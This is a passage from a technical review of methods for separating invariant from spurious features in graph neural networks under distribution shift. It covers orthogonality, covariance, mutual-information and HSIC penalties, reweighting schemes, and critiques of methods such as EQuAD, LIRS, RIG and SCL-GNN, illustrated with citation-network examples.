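A cross-covariance penalty looks at all papers together. Let $Z^{inv}$ be the matrix whose rows are the invariant branches, with $p$ columns, and $Z^{spu}$ the same for the spurious branches, with $q$ columns. A bar means that the mean of each column has been subtracted:

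$$\mathcal{L}_{cov} = \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\,(\bar Z^{inv})^{\top}\bar Z^{spu}\Big\|_F^2$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry is the covariance between one coordinate of the invariant branch and one of the spurious branch. Computing the penalty takes about $npq$ multiplications. With 64 coordinates in each branch, that is 4,096 per paper, compared with 64 for the per-node penalty.

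Zero cross-covariance does not imply zero inner products. If each branch has one coordinate, and a separate coin toss sets each coordinate to +1 or −1 for every paper, the covariance is zero up to sampling error, but the product is nonzero for every paper.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization*, apply orthogonality to clusters of nodes. Their method, Cluster Information Transfer (CIT), computes a matrix $S$ whose entries are the weights with which each node belongs to each of $M$ clusters. The weights of a node add up to one. The loss is

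$$\mathcal{L}_o = \left\|\frac{S^{\top}S}{\|S^{\top}S\|_F} - \frac{I_M}{\sqrt M}\right\|_F$$

where $I_M$ is the identity matrix, and it costs about $nM^2$ multiplications. It reaches zero when every node belongs wholly to one cluster and all clusters are the same size. With four clusters, putting every node in the same one gives a loss of 1. CIT needs this term because its other clustering loss rewards keeping linked nodes together, which a single giant cluster does perfectly.

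The clusters then help to generate training examples. CIT summarises each cluster by the mean $H_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of its node vectors, and moves node $i$ from its own cluster $k$ to a randomly chosen cluster $j$:

$$z_i' = \sigma_j\,\frac{z_i - H_k}{\sigma_k} + H_j$$

For example, if cluster $k$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in one coordinate, and cluster $j$ has mean 10 and standard deviation 3, a paper at 3 moves to 13. It is still one standard deviation above the mean, now that of its new cluster. CIT also adds random noise to the new mean and standard deviation, and trains the classifier on a mixture of moved and unmoved nodes with their original labels.

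This resembles EERM, except that CIT edits vectors instead of links. It has a similar weakness. Densely linked groups in a citation network probably correspond to subjects, so moving a database paper into a machine-learning cluster while keeping its label can teach the GNN to ignore valid evidence. $\mathcal{L}_o$ compares only cluster memberships, so it does not separate invariant from spurious features within a node's vector.

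### What a zero penalty allows

Let $a$ be a paper's citation count. If the invariant branch outputs $(a, 0)$ and the spurious branch outputs $(0, a)$, their inner product is zero for every paper, although both contain the same number. A network can easily learn this solution, because it only has to write the count to different coordinates. The cross-covariance penalty detects the copy, since one entry of the matrix is the variance of $a$.

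The cross-covariance penalty fails on non-linear copies. Let $x$ be −1 for a paper with unusually few citations, 0 for a typical one and 1 for one with unusually many, each for a third of the papers. The mean of $x$ is zero and so is the mean of $x^3$, so the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[x^3] - \mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 0$$

But $x$ determines $x^2$ completely. The information they share is therefore the whole entropy of $x^2$, which is 1 for two thirds of the papers and 0 for the rest:

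$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.918\ \text{bits}$$

The branches $(x, 0)$ and $(0, x^2)$ even satisfy both penalties at once.

The penalties give only limited guarantees. The per-node penalty rules out two identical non-zero vectors, but rotating one of them by 90 degrees satisfies the penalty. Zero cross-covariance means that no linear function of one branch is correlated with any linear function of the other, and rotating a branch doesn't change this. So if the spurious branch contains the citation count as a coordinate, a linear classifier on the invariant branch can't produce scores that correlate with the count in the training data.

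That guarantee can bring the unstable feature into the invariant branch when stable and unstable features are correlated. Take the earlier example in which 90% of heavily cited training papers are about machine learning. Let $v$ be +1 for machine-learning vocabulary and −1 for database vocabulary, and let $c$ be +1 for heavily cited papers and −1 for the others. Their correlation in training is 0.8. If the spurious branch is $c$, the invariant branch can't be $v$, but it can be $v - 0.8c$, which has zero covariance with $c$. Because this expression includes $c$, a heavily cited machine-learning paper scores 0.2 and a rarely cited one scores 1.8, though their vocabulary is the same. When the correlation flips to −0.8 at test time, the covariance between the branches becomes −1.6.

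Keeping $v$ in the invariant branch and putting $c - 0.8v$ in the spurious one satisfies the penalty equally well. The prediction loss favours this split if the vocabulary determines the label, while a loss that trains the spurious branch to reproduce the citation count itself favours the other split. The penalty also stays the same if the two branches swap contents, so another loss term must determine which branch is invariant.

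### Domain separation networks

An early and influential two-branch penalty comes from image classification, where Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, supplied several such terms. They had labelled images from a source domain, such as synthetic traffic signs, and unlabelled images from a target domain, such as photographs of real ones. A shared encoder computes $h_c$ for images from both domains, and each domain has a private encoder that computes $h_p$. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

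- The task loss trains a classifier on the shared vector alone, using the source labels.
- The reconstruction loss requires a decoder to recover the image from $h_c + h_p$, so the private encoder can't simply output zeros.
- The difference loss is the orthogonality penalty, $\|H_c^{\top}H_p\|_F^2$, computed in each domain and added up. The rows of $H_c$ and $H_p$ are the shared and private vectors.
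- The similarity loss makes the shared vectors of the two domains look alike. In one version, a second classifier tries to tell from $h_c$ which domain an image came from, and the shared encoder learns to make it fail.

The similarity loss makes the split meaningful by penalizing information that reveals the domain in the shared vector but not in the private one. Computing this loss requires knowing which domain each image belongs to, which amounts to having environment labels. It also requires target images during training, which are not available for a GNN that must handle an unknown future shift.

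The difference loss does not subtract column means. This matters if the branches end in a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. A sum of non-negative products is zero only if every product is zero, so the loss can reach zero only if, for each input, at least one branch outputs all zeros. Subtracting the means first avoids this.

Bousmalis and colleagues compared their model with a domain-adversarial network, which has the similarity loss but no private encoders. When trained on photographed house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, their model reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the domain-adversarial network. On traffic signs the gain was smaller, from 92.9% to 93.1%. Their model adds private encoders, reconstruction and the orthogonality penalty all at once, so these comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect. They chose each method's settings, such as the weight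 of each loss, using a small labelled set from the target domain.

*Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) argues that the orthogonality constraint may be too weak to remove redundancy between the shared and private vectors. It instead uses a domain classifier to enforce an information-based criterion. The counterexamples above support this argument about the constraint's weakness.

Similar designs exist for graphs. *Population Graph Cross-Network Node Classification for Autism Detection Across Sample Groups* (2024) uses ASN as a baseline. ASN has one GCN encoder for the source graph, another for the target graph, a shared encoder, and an adversarial discriminator. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) gives a general loss for adaptation methods of this type. The loss has one term that separates the components, another that reconstructs the graph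 from all of them together, and others, such as domain classification, that give particular components the desired properties.

Several recent node-level methods apply orthogonality to something other than a pair of branches. *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) pushes the feature columns of a single representation towards orthogonality, separately in the source and target graphs. *Unified Multi-Domain Graph Pre-training for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Graphs* (2026) applies the constraint to attention vectors that combine several pre-trained encoders, and removing it lowered accuracy slightly but consistently. *A Cross-graph Tuning-free GNN Prompting Framework* (2026) penalises similarity between the vectors that represent different labels, to keep the classes apart. Lu and colleagues split the representation in two, but none of their four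 training objectives is an orthogonality penalty. Results from these methods are therefore poor evidence for or against orthogonal branches.

### Reweighting the training nodes

Another approach reweights the training nodes instead of splitting the representation. For example, if heavily cited papers are mostly about machine learning, giving more weight to those on other topics removes the correlation between citation count and topic in the weighted data.

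Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Graph Neural Networks with Agnostic Label Selection Bias*, developed this for node classification when the choice of which nodes to label is biased. For example, an annotator interested in interdisciplinary work might mostly label papers that cite other subjects. To simulate this bias on Cora and two other citation networks, they computed the share of each node's neighbours whose label differed from its own. Nodes at or above the average share entered the training set with probability $\epsilon$, and the others with probability $1-\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the accuracy of a GCN and a GAT fell steadily.

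Their explanation assumes that the stable coordinates $S$ of a representation carry all the available information about the label, and that the unstable coordinates $V$ add none. The label is

$$Y = S\beta_S + g(S) + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is a non-linear function that the network's final linear layer can't fit. If $V$ is correlated with $g(S)$ in the training data, least squares gives it some weight as a stand-in for the missing term. A network may therefore rely on spurious features even in the fully informative case.

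Since nobody knows which coordinates are stable, the method tries to decorrelate all of them. Let $h_{ij}$ be coordinate $j$ of node $i$. The node weights $w_i$ are non-negative, add up to $n$, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{VD} = \sum_{j\neq k}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i h_{ij}h_{ik} - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i h_{ij}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i h_{ik}\Big)\Big)^2$$

Each bracket is a weighted covariance. A refined version multiplies each squared covariance by $\alpha_j^2\alpha_k^2$, where $\alpha_j$ measures how much the final layer uses coordinate $j$. It also penalises large weights $w_i$ through the sum of their squares. Training alternates between updating the GNN on the weighted classification loss and updating the $w_i$ with the GNN fixed. The extra computation per round grows as $np^2$, where $n$ now counts only the labelled nodes.

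Zero covariance is again a weak condition. If the stable coordinate is $x$ from the example above, $g(x) = x^2$, and an unstable coordinate equals $x^2$ in the training data, then the two coordinates are already uncorrelated, yet the unstable one fits $g$ perfectly. Fan and colleagues note that adding powers and products of the coordinates to the objective would account for non-linear relations.

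They apply the weights one layer before the output, relying on a theorem that uncorrelated coordinates stay uncorrelated after any linear aggregation over neighbours. The proof assumes that the nodes are independent draws, but linked papers are not. Suppose two papers cite each other. Their first coordinates are independent values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each paper's second coordinate equals the other paper's first. Within each paper the coordinates are uncorrelated, but averaging over the pair makes both equal to $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Coordinates that depend on neighbours are common on graphs, so it is safer to measure the correlation after the last aggregation.

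In *Causal invariant geographic network representations with feature and structural distribution shifts*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) combine reweighting with neighbour selection. Their method, FSM-IRL, first assigns each neighbour a sampling weight, based on its estimated causal effect on the label if it is similar to the node and on an attention score if it is dissimilar. The GNN then aggregates the neighbours with the highest weights. Finally, the method learns a loss weight for each training node that makes the coordinates of the representation as independent as possible under HSIC, a measure of dependence that also captures non-linear relations. They describe this last step as maximising orthogonality, although it reweights the nodes and does not set any inner product to zero.

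For whole graphs, OOD-GNN reweights the training graphs and handles non-linear relations with random Fourier features, which are cosine functions with random frequencies and shifts, applied to each coordinate before computing covariances. In the example above, the cosine of $x$ correlates with $x^2$, so this test detects a relation that the plain covariance misses. *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* (2023) criticises OOD-GNN for the amount of computation needed to find weights over all the data, though Wang, He and colleagues report that OOD-GNN includes a scalable weight estimator to address this.

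### The loss of effective sample size

Zhang and Dai (2026) argue in *SCL-GNN* that decorrelation methods often reduce the effective sample size and so harm generalisation. Effective sample size is commonly measured as $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $n$ when all $n$ sample weights $w_i$ are equal and falls as they become more uneven.

In the citation example, 100 training papers might include 45 heavily cited machine-learning papers, 45 rarely cited database papers, and five of each remaining combination. To give all four combinations the same total weight, each of the 90 typical papers gets a weight of 5/9 and each of the ten exceptions gets 5. This removes the correlation but reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 36. The ten exceptions now carry half the total weight, so mislabelling one of them would do a lot of damage.

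The objective also permits a solution with more even weights. Giving every rarely cited paper a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 2 makes the citation count constant, so its covariance with the vocabulary is zero. The effective sample size is then 50, and this solution has a lower penalty on $w_i^2$. Unfortunately, dropping all the database papers instead gives an equally good score.

The problem grows with the number of coordinates. A representation with 64 coordinates has 2,016 pairs to decorrelate, while Kipf and Welling's version of Cora has 140 labelled training papers. Putting all the weight on one paper makes every covariance zero but reduces the effective sample size to one. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation needs a very large sample. They claim their refined version keeps the effective sample larger because it concentrates on the coordinates the classifier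 uses. They expect the plain version to be more stable when there are plenty of labels.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Reweight for Graph Neural Network* that many correlations are harmless and that removing them wastes data. Zhang and Dai make the same objection more briefly, in one sentence about earlier work. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) made a similar point about molecules in *Generalizing Graph Neural Networks on Out-Of-Distribution Graphs*. The nitrogen and oxygen atoms of an NO₂ group may occupy different coordinates, but they belong together in every environment. Their method, StableGNN, therefore pools nodes into subgraphs and learns weights that remove dependence only between subgraphs.

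Chen, Xiao and colleagues instead group coordinates whose correlation stays steady across the training graphs, and use the weights to remove only the correlations between groups. (The definition under their formula selects pairs within a group, which contradicts their text and is presumably a mistake.) They also tune the weights on separate validation graphs to limit overfitting. Identifying steady correlations requires several graphs, so applying the idea to a single citation network would require dividing it first, for instance by publication year.

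## Mutual-information and independence penalties

A covariance penalty is zero for $x$ and $x^2$ in the earlier example, although $x$ determines $x^2$. Mutual information and the kernel measure HSIC detect this dependence, because both are zero only when two variables are independent. However, they are harder to compute, and it is a bigger problem for them that the true invariant and spurious features are usually dependent.

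### Bounds on mutual information

The mutual information of two variables $U$ and $V$ is

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Computing the mutual information between two yes-or-no variables takes a table of four probabilities. A branch with 64 coordinates would have $2^{64}$ possible values even if each coordinate could only be high or low, so no dataset could be large enough to estimate all the probabilities in such a table. Methods therefore train an auxiliary network and use it to compute a bound on the mutual information.

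Contrastive learning gives a lower bound, usually called InfoNCE. The auxiliary network sees $u_i$ for one paper together with the $v_j$ of $K$ papers, including the right one, and gives each pairing a score $s(u_i, v_j)$:

$$I(U;V) \;\ge\; \log_2 K + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(u_i,v_j)}}\right]$$

The better the network picks out the matching pair, the higher the bound, up to a ceiling of $\log_2 K$, which is 8 bits for 256 papers. The bound suits a term that training should maximise, since the true value is at least as high. Chen and colleagues' 2022 method uses a contrastive loss this way to increase the information shared by the invariant subgraphs of two graphs with the same label. *Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* also relies on contrastive learning. Similarly, the entropy of the label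 minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the information that a representation carries about the label.

A separation penalty has to be minimised, and there a lower bound is risky. It can fall because the branches share less, or because the auxiliary network no longer recognises what they share. An upper bound is safer. Cheng and colleagues proposed one in 2020 under the name CLUB:

$$I_{CLUB} = \mathbb{E}_{p(u,v)}\big[\log_2 p(v \mid u)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(u)p(v)}\big[\log_2 p(v \mid u)\big]$$

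It measures how much better $u$ predicts the $v$ of its own paper than the $v$ of a randomly chosen one. But $p(v \mid u)$ is unknown, so an auxiliary network has to approximate it, and a poor approximation can make the estimate lower than the true value.

### What HSIC detects

HSIC needs no auxiliary network. For $m$ papers, the standard estimator, which Zhang and Dai use in their method SCL-GNN, is

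$$\widehat{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K P L P), \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-\|u_i-u_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad P = I - \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

$K$ contains the similarity of each pair of papers in $u$, and $L$ contains the same for $v$. Multiplying by $P$ subtracts the row and column means. The trace then sums the products of matching entries, so it is large if papers that are similar in $u$ are also similar in $v$.

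With $\sigma = 1$ in both kernels, HSIC between $x$ and $x^2$ converges to about 0.014 as the sample grows, compared with zero for independent variables. This value is not in bits and depends on the kernel width $\sigma$. With a very wide kernel, HSIC becomes proportional to the squared covariance and does not detect the relation. With a very narrow kernel, the estimate is $1/(m-1)$ for any $m$ samples without repeated values.

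For $m$ samples, each HSIC kernel matrix has $m^2$ entries. That is about 29 billion for Arxiv's 169,343 papers, so in practice one would compute HSIC on batches. The estimator also assumes that the samples are independent.

### The correct split has a non-zero penalty

Suppose that a fair coin decides whether a paper's label $Y$ is machine learning or databases. The paper's vocabulary $C$ points to the right label 90% of the time and its citation count $S$ 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right for 72% of papers and both are wrong for 2%, so they agree on 74%. The information they share is

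$$I(C;S) = 1 + 0.74\log_2 0.74 + 0.26\log_2 0.26 \approx 0.17 \text{ bits}$$

A network that puts exactly $C$ in one branch and exactly $S$ in the other therefore has a penalty of 0.17 bits. To reduce the penalty to zero, it has to represent $C$ or $S$ less accurately.

If the spurious branch stays equal to $S$, an invariant branch computed from the vocabulary alone is useless, because any information about $C$ is also information about $S$. A branch that uses both signals can do a little better. It could copy $C$ whenever $C$ and $S$ disagree, and when they agree, copy $C$ about 68% of the time and output the opposite otherwise. This branch is independent of $S$ and matches the label for 67% of papers, the most that any branch independent of $S$ can achieve, compared with 90% for $C$.

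The network can also damage the spurious branch, for instance by making it constant, and put both signals in the invariant one. This can lower the prediction loss, since adding $S$ to $C$ reduces the best possible cross-entropy from 0.47 to 0.36 bits. Accuracy doesn't improve, because the vocabulary is still the better predictor when the two disagree, but the predicted probabilities become more precise.

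A better estimator would not solve this problem, though a bad one makes it worse. Even with the exact conditional probabilities, CLUB gives 0.36 bits here, about twice the true value. It gives zero when its auxiliary network has learned nothing and assigns 50% to each outcome.

### Conditioning on the label

Among machine-learning papers, vocabulary and citation count both indicate the correct class 72% of the time, which is the product of their individual accuracies (90% × 80%). The same holds for database papers. So $C$ and $S$ are independent given $Y$, and a penalty on $I(C;S \mid Y)$, the dependence that remains within each class, is zero for the correct split.

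This is the partially informative case, $C \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S$, in which the label is the only link between the two features. In the fully informative case, $Y \leftarrow C \rightarrow S$, the topic affects the citation count directly. For example, database papers on data mining may attract more citations than those on query languages, which would make topic and citation count dependent among papers with the same label. Suppose the topic is a fair coin flip, the label matches it 90% of the time, and the citation count matches it 80% of the time, again with independent errors. Then $I(C;S \mid Y)$ is about 0.10 bits, so the label-conditional penalty also penalizes the correct split. This mutual information is zero only in special cases, such as when the label determines the topic completely.

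The two causal graphs imply different conditions:

| Condition | Fully informative: $Y \leftarrow C \rightarrow S \leftarrow E$ | Partially informative: $C \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow E$ |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ independent of $S$ | generally false | generally false |
| $C$ independent of $S$, given $Y$ | generally false | true |
| $S$ independent of $Y$, given $C$ | true | generally false |
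| $C$ independent of $E$ | true | true |

On a citation network, the label-conditional penalty may be wrong even in the partially informative case. In Wang and colleagues' model, a paper's spurious feature depends on the paper's own label and those of its neighbours. The neighbours also contribute to the paper's stable signal, so the spurious feature and the stable signal remain dependent when only the paper's own label is fixed. Any estimate within a class is also very noisy with 20 labelled papers per class, as in Kipf and Welling's version of Cora.

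$C$ and $E$ are independent in both graphs, but a penalty based on this independence needs environment labels. For whole graphs, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, instead make the weaker assumption that changes of environment affect the non-causal part more than the causal part. They found that the norm of a GNN's representation shrinks as the shift grows, so they search for the subgraph with the largest norm, which requires no environment labels. Their theorem states that leaving out part of the causal subgraph increases the shift. This can't be true for the usual measures of distance between distributions, because an empty subgraph never shifts, so the prediction loss has to keep the causal part in. On a citation network, the mix of topics changes over the years, which makes the weaker assumption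 more plausible than full independence.

### Learning the spurious features first

The penalties above treat the two branches symmetrically. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, break the symmetry by learning the spurious features first. Their method for whole graphs, EQuAD, has three steps:

1. A GNN trains without labels on the infomax objective, which maximises the mutual information between each node's vector and the vector of the whole graph. The method keeps the results from several architectures and stages of training.
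2. Simple classifiers learn to predict the label from these graph vectors. Their scores are supposed to show how strongly each graph's spurious features point to each class.
3. A new GNN trains from scratch on the labels, with an added loss that uses the scores and is meant to remove the spurious features.

The first step works by weight of numbers. Suppose each node in the spurious part carries at least $\delta_l$ bits more about $S$ than about $C$, and each node in the invariant part carries at most $\delta_r$ bits more about $C$ than about $S$. If $C$ and $S$ have equal entropy and the graph vector has limited capacity, Yao and colleagues prove that the vector contains only spurious features when

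$$\frac{|G_s|}{|G_c|} > \frac{\delta_r}{\delta_l}$$

where $|G_s|$ and $|G_c|$ are the numbers of nodes in the two parts. This is plausible for a molecule whose activity depends on a small functional group. It is much less plausible for the ego-graph of a database paper, where most of the neighbours are probably database papers too. Infomax might then learn the subject, and the later steps would treat the subject as spurious.

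The removal step is meant to make the learned invariant features $\hat C$ independent of the environment $E$. Yao and colleagues replace $I(E;\hat C)$ with $I(S;\hat C)$, which they present as an upper bound. They derive $I(S;\hat C) + I(\hat C;\hat C \mid S)$ and drop the second term because it is positive. But dropping a positive term makes the expression smaller, so this doesn't establish an upper bound. Even if $I(S;\hat C)$ were an upper bound, the target would be $I(S;\hat C) = 0$, which the true features in the coin example don't satisfy.

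The loss itself is a cross-entropy between the spurious scores $s_i$ from the second step and the new network's outputs $\hat s_i$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}\log \hat s_{ij}$$

Yao and colleagues illustrate the loss with one class in which half the graphs have scores of (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). They state that the loss is smallest when the network outputs (0.5, 0.5), which carries no information about the spurious pattern. But (0.5, 0.5) is the best output only if the network has to give every graph the same one. A network that can tell the halves apart can lower the loss from 1 bit to 0.47 by reproducing their scores. As written, the loss rewards a network for encoding the spurious pattern, unless something else already restricts it to invariant features.

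The theorem for this step also assumes the scores within each class are balanced around 0.5, so that spurious features mislead as often as they help. Training data with a spurious correlation violate this by definition. EQuAD compensates with weights of $(1-s^\gamma)/\gamma$, where $s$ is the spurious score for the correct class and $\gamma$ is a hyperparameter. In the coin example, a classifier trained on the citation count gives the correct class a score of 0.8 for 80% of papers and 0.2 for the rest. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so both groups get the same total weight, as the theorem requires. Other values of $\gamma$ don't balance the groups exactly. The weights apply only to the added loss, not the ordinary prediction loss.

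### Suppressing the invariant part

In *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) revised this approach in a method called LIRS. One motivation is that methods that learn invariant features directly may stop once they have learned enough to fit the training data. To test this, they built synthetic graphs that each contained three subgraphs, any one of which determined the label. They then removed two of the three from correctly classified test graphs. A network that had learned all three should hardly change its prediction. On one version of the data, the distance between the distribution of changes in predicted probability and no change was 0.36 for IRMv1, 0.32 for VREx and 0.15 for LIRS.

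LIRS changes the infomax step to depend less on the sizes of the two parts. It maximises the information that the graph vector shares with nodes in the spurious part and minimises the information it shares with nodes in the invariant part:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_G\,\frac{1}{|G|}\Big(\sum_{i \in G_s} I(\hat h_i; \hat h_G) - \sum_{i \in G_c} I(\hat h_i; \hat h_G)\Big)$$

Here $\hat h_i$ and $\hat h_G$ are the vectors of node $i$ and the graph. This objective requires knowing the invariant part, which is what the method is supposed to find. LIRS gets a first guess from GSAT, an existing method that selects the nodes most important for the prediction. It then removes the guessed part and checks whether the predicted probability of the correct label drops by more than a threshold. If it does, LIRS uses the objective above for that graph. Otherwise, it uses plain infomax.

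The check measures whether the network relies on the selected nodes, not whether they are invariant. If the network relies on a spurious subgraph, removing it also causes a large drop. LIRS would then suppress the spurious nodes and learn from the invariant ones, the reverse of what it is designed to do. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the first guess distort the objective, and show that the distortion grows with the share of wrongly selected nodes.

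The LIRS paper also criticises how EQuAD computes its scores. If a spurious pattern occurs in 90% of the graphs of both classes, a classifier trained to predict the class gives a score of one half whether or not the pattern is present, so the scores don't show which graphs contain it. LIRS instead clusters the spurious vectors within each class and trains a linear classifier to predict the cluster. Like the label-conditional penalty, this compares only graphs of the same class.

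However, the removal loss is also a cross-entropy that falls as the network predicts the clusters better, so it raises the same doubt as EQuAD's. Both methods did well in their own benchmark comparisons, and LIRS lost accuracy in an ablation that removed its within-class loss. Some part of the procedure seems to help, but it isn't clear from the published arguments which part.

### Removing the correlation with weights

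*Disentangling Invariant Subgraph via Variance Contrastive Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the spurious correlation first, but removes it by reweighting the training graphs. A GNN divides each graph into an invariant and a variant subgraph, and contrastive learning on the variant subgraphs estimates the strength of the spurious correlation. Inverse propensity weighting then cancels this correlation by giving more weight to training graphs whose combination of features and label is less likely.

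In the coin example, 80% of the papers with a given label have a citation count that matches it, so each gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The remaining 20% each get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. In the weighted data, the citation count no longer predicts the label, but the vocabulary still predicts it with 90% accuracy. The effective sample size falls to 64% of the original.

In this example, the weights also resolve the conflict over independence, because an unconditional penalty on the weighted data would be zero for the correct split. Vocabulary and citation count are linked only through the label, so once weighting makes the count independent of the label, the count is also independent of the vocabulary. In the fully informative case, the topic still links vocabulary and count, so they generally remain dependent after weighting.

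This reweighting works only if the variant subgraph is the spurious part. If it contained the vocabulary, the weights would remove the valid correlation. Li and colleagues state that they can recover the true subgraphs in theory. But the method uses no environment labels, so any such guarantee requires an assumption about the data that distinguishes the two worlds in the earlier table. The method also needs every spurious pattern to occur with every label. For example, if the training set contains no rarely cited machine-learning papers, reweighting cannot compensate for their absence.

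### Redundant information about the label

RIG, the method of Halder and colleagues, leaves the dependence between the two parts in place and looks at what each part contributes to predicting the label. It uses partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two variables carry about $Y$ into four non-negative amounts:

$$I(Y;C,S) = Uni(Y{:}C|S) + Uni(Y{:}S|C) + Red(Y{:}C,S) + Syn(Y{:}C,S)$$

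Unique information about the label $Y$ is available from only one of the variables $C$ and $S$, redundant information from either alone, and synergistic information only from both together. The unique information in $S$ is the smallest value of $I(Y;S \mid C)$ over all joint distributions that preserve the joint distribution of $C$ with $Y$ and of $S$ with $Y$. The other amounts follow from it.

In the coin example, randomly flipping the vocabulary signal for one paper in eight produces a signal that is right 80% of the time, the same accuracy as the citation count. That signal would add nothing to the vocabulary, so the citation count has zero unique information. The redundant information is 0.278 bits, the vocabulary's unique information is 0.253 bits, and the remaining 0.105 bits are synergy.

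Halder and colleagues prove that $S$ has no unique information in the fully informative case. It also has none in the coin example, which is partially informative, so this quantity can't be used to tell which causal graph applies. They use the decomposition mainly to criticise an objective from Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper, which maximises $I(\hat G_s;Y)$ for the estimated spurious subgraph $\hat G_s$, as long as it doesn't exceed $I(\hat G_c;Y)$ for the invariant one. In the partially informative case, $S$ can be the stronger signal. If the citation count were right 95% of the time, it would carry 0.71 bits about the label, compared with 0.53 for the vocabulary. The correct split would then violate the constraint, and the method would move part of $S$ into the invariant subgraph to satisfy it.

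RIG drops the constraint and maximises $I(Y;\hat G_c) + Red(Y{:}\hat G_c,\hat G_s)$. After a warm-up on the prediction loss alone, it alternates between two stages:

- With the split fixed, two encoders process the invariant and the spurious subgraph. They learn to produce the same output from both, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the output for the spurious one. How well it does this serves as the estimate of redundancy.
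- With those encoders fixed, RIG updates the split and the main classifier. The loss rewards predicting the label from each subgraph and includes a contrastive term taken from GALA, which relies on GALA's assistant model.

The estimate comes from a lower bound called intersection information, which counts only what can be computed exactly from each part separately. In the coin example, all four combinations of vocabulary and citation count occur, so only a constant can be computed from each separately. The bound is therefore zero, although the redundancy is 0.278 bits. RIG replaces the exact match with a penalty on squared differences, which allows a positive estimate but no longer guarantees a lower bound. The second stage omits this penalty, so the spurious subgraph can gain label information in that stage that the invariant subgraph lacks.

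Redundancy alone doesn't identify the spurious part. If a graph contains two stable subgraphs that each determine the label, putting one in each part gives maximal redundancy. The same problem arises for a database paper with thirty references to other database papers, because half of the references predict the label almost as well as all of them. RIG therefore still needs GALA's contrastive term to identify the stable part, so it also relies on GALA's assumptions about how the spurious correlation varies in training.

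### High dependence and low importance

SCL-GNN does not compare two branches. Zhang and Dai designed it for node classification, and it looks for spurious correlations between a node's representation and the network's own class scores. It proceeds as follows:

1. A GNN trains on the labelled nodes.
2. HSIC, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, measures the dependence between the class scores and the representation.
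3. A method called Grad-CAM measures importance through the gradient of the scores, meaning how much they change when the representation changes slightly.
4. The loss adds up $\max(0,\ HSIC - importance)$ over the labelled and unlabelled nodes outside the test set.
5. A separate module learns to adjust the network's weights to reduce this loss. The module and the GNN take turns, with one gradient step for the GNN in each round.

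The loss treats a correlation as spurious if dependence is high and importance is low. The abstract calls the target correlations "irrelevant but influential", which is closer to the opposite.

Suppose one coordinate of the representation holds the vocabulary and another holds the citation count, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If the network uses only the vocabulary, its scores still depend statistically on the citation count, but their gradient with respect to the count is zero. The criterion therefore flags the count, even though it does no harm. If the network uses only the citation count, both dependence and gradient are high for that coordinate, so the criterion may not flag it, and the network that will fail under a shift gets the smaller penalty.

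Zhang and Dai's formal definition doesn't match the causal one either. They call a feature spurious if it can't help the model predict the label correctly and is associated with more than one class. The vocabulary in the coin example is associated with both classes, because it is wrong for 10% of papers. But a feature that is spurious in the causal sense does help prediction in some environments. The criterion can't detect these differences between environments, because neither HSIC nor the gradient here uses the true label or the environment. If a network uses vocabulary and citation count in the same way, the criterion gives them the same score, whichever is stable.

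The definition fits overfitting better than it fits distribution shift. Zhang and Dai stress that spurious correlations also hurt accuracy when training and test data come from the same distribution. With few labelled nodes, some features match the label by coincidence, and a penalty computed on both labelled and unlabelled nodes might discourage the network from relying on them. That would reduce overfitting, which can also improve accuracy on shifted data, but it does not require separating invariant from spurious features.

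The size of the penalty is also partly arbitrary because HSIC is rescaled but the gradient is not. Multiplying all class scores by a constant above one therefore raises positive importance values and lowers the loss without changing any predicted class. HSIC measures dependence across a sample of papers, but the published formula applies it to the scores and vector of a single node and does not specify which $m$ observations it compares.

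## Gates that split the representation and ways of recombining it

The penalties in the last two sections measure the overlap between two branches but do not produce the branches. Many methods produce them with a gate, a set of learned weights between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal passes through. A gate can act on the coordinates of a node's vector, on the edges of the graph, or on the outputs of several parallel branches. A method also needs a fusion rule, which determines what the classifier receives after the split. The usual rule discards the spurious branch, but some researchers argue for keeping it.

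### Gates on coordinates

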